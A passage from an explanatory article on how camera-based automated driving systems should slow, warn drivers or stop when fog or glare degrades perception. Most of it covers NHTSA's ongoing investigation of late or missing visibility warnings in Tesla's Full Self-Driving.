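| 15 m | 41 km/h | 29 km/h |
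| 25 m | 56 km/h | 39 km/h |
| 50 m | 83 km/h | 57 km/h |
| 100 m | 123 km/h | 83 km/h |

These speeds are for stationary obstacles and leave no margin. They also assume that the detection distance is known, but the car can only infer it from signals such as visibility.

A car takes time to slow to a safe speed. The next table shows how long several responses take at 100 km/h and how far the car travels during each one.

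| Response at 100 km/h | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The car brakes hard to a stop on a dry road | 4.5 s | 69 m |
| The car slows gently to 60 km/h (2 m/s²) | 5.6 s | 123 m |
| An alerted driver brakes hard after 2.5 seconds | 6.5 s | 125 m |
| The car lengthens the gap to the vehicle ahead by 28 m, driving 10 km/h slower | 10 s | 250 m |
| The driver gets ten seconds to take over | 10 s | 278 m |
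| The car stops gently in its lane (2 m/s²) | 14 s | 193 m |

Slowing down helps immediately, even if the warning comes late. If the car recognises a fog bank only 50 metres ahead and brakes gently, it enters the fog at 86 km/h instead of 100. That is still too fast for dense fog, but an impact would be less severe. Harder braking would reduce the speed further but raise the risk of a rear-end collision.

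A longer gap gives the car more time to respond if the vehicle ahead brakes and the model detects this late. In dense fog, the gap needed at high speed may be longer than the distance at which the model can detect the vehicle ahead, in which case the car also has to slow down.

A developer can switch off functions such as lane changes or exclude certain conditions from the ODD. In *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, Lambert (2026) reports that Elon Musk attributed the limits on Tesla's robotaxi service at night to pets, which are hard to see in the dark. Such a rule needs no warning time because the operator knows when it will get dark, but it can't deal with glare that appears as the car leaves a tunnel.

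**Driver takeover.** At Level 3, the driver may be reading when the takeover request comes. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts a risk-reducing manoeuvre by itself. At 100 km/h, the car travels 278 metres in that time, and a camera that can see only 100 metres can't detect a hazard that far ahead. The car therefore has to keep driving safely for those ten seconds with the same perception that caused the request, so it makes sense for it to start slowing at once rather than wait for the driver.

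At Level 2 the driver should already be watching the road, so the handover can in principle be immediate, but its speed depends on how alert the driver is. A drowsy driver may need far longer than 2.5 seconds to react to a warning. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA raised concerns about a function that could encourage drowsy people to turn on its driver-assistance system, although Tesla's manuals require an attentive driver at all times.

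A car without a driver eventually has to stop if its perception doesn't recover. The hard shoulder or a car park is safer than a traffic lane, but reaching one may require a lane change, for which the car has to detect vehicles beside and behind it. Stopping in the lane is simpler but can be deadly. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Tesla Model 3 that was stationary on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, with driver assistance engaged when another vehicle hit it from behind. Whatever made that car stop, a car that stopped because of fog would face the same danger, and the fog would also hide it from following drivers. Crawling to the next exit can therefore be safer than stopping, as long as the car can still detect obstacles far enough ahead.

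Slowing unnecessarily by 10 km/h is a nuisance, but stopping unnecessarily on a motorway may cause a crash. A developer can therefore use a sensitive threshold for slowing down and a much stricter one for stopping.

### The investigation of Tesla's FSD

The US regulator NHTSA is investigating late or missing warnings in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system that relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began removing radar in 2021, it also introduced software to recognise when the cameras' view had become unreliable. NHTSA is examining whether this software works well enough.

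NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on October 17, 2024, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) records that a Tesla killed a pedestrian in one crash and that another involved an injury. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles and examined whether FSD reacts appropriately to poor visibility.

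On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a deeper examination of a suspected defect. By then it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) defines the alleged defect more narrowly, as failing to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions with missing or late warnings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. An alarm that sounds when a tracked object disappears could have helped only if FSD had detected the vehicle first.

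The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA is looking at six more recent incidents that may be related. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and updated versions of Tesla's warning system. Tesla started work on the update on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. This does not establish that the update would have prevented those three, and it suggests that the update would have made no difference in the other six.

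Nine crashes can't show how often the warnings fail, because NHTSA collected only cases that ended in a collision, which leaves out drives on which FSD warned the driver in time. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labels had kept it from identifying all crashes in a uniform way, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. To estimate a failure rate, NHTSA would need to know how often FSD encountered conditions that degrade its perception and what it did each time.

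### What the regulator asked for in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of July 2, contains 24 requests. Several concern quantities that an engineer would need to judge the system:

- **Distances.** The agency wants the greatest distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Engineers could compare these with stopping distances.
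- **Times.** It asks how long FSD takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, then to alert the driver, and finally to disengage. An alert one second before impact at 100 km/h leaves 28 metres. A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react would not have touched the brake.
- **Correct and false alarms.** For two versions of the software that recognises poor visibility, it requests the number of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases, along with the thresholds.
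- **Trade-offs.** It asks what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected how often FSD missed real hazards.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla softened a warning in 2024 and requests any studies behind the decision. An update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Without the chime, a driver who is looking away could miss the alert and react later. Tesla may have had a good reason for the change, since drivers learn to ignore alarms that sound too often. Based on the circumstances of the nine crashes, the agency thinks drivers may not have known that FSD had reached its limits, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

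The agency also requested messages, test records and safety assessments related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the company had submitted earlier in the investigation. The agency considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Its contents aren't public, so Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* is guessing from the title when it says the document almost certainly shows radar detecting what cameras miss.

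### Tesla's position and the state of the inquiry

Tesla's public case rests on better cameras and software and a supervising driver. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company said that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of performance in glare. If this means the network uses raw sensor values, it could preserve some detail, but not in pixels that glare has already saturated. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the cars with the feature.

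Musk told Electrek that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but that no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. He thinks ordinary radar adds more noise than useful information and makes the car less safe. Electrek disputes that suitable radar was unavailable. Investigators don't need to settle this argument to reach a conclusion, because a camera-only car could still warn its driver in time if it detected that its view was poor.

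Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and doesn't make the car autonomous. But NHTSA asks the company to justify fifteen of its statements, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes this has less reason to take over when snow or fog reduces visibility.

The answers were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to September 23, including those on photon counting, the individual crashes and "Radar Saves Us". The detection distances and alert times were still due in August. At the time of the memo, the inquiry was open and the agency had not concluded that the cars have a defect.

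Tesla has since begun releasing a new version of FSD to early-access users. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* reports the company's claim that critical driver interventions have fallen 25-fold, but gives no baseline. Even with a clear baseline, that figure would not be enough to answer NHTSA's question. Drivers might intervene less because the car makes fewer mistakes, or because they trust it more and watch less closely, and the overall average could differ from the result in fog and glare.
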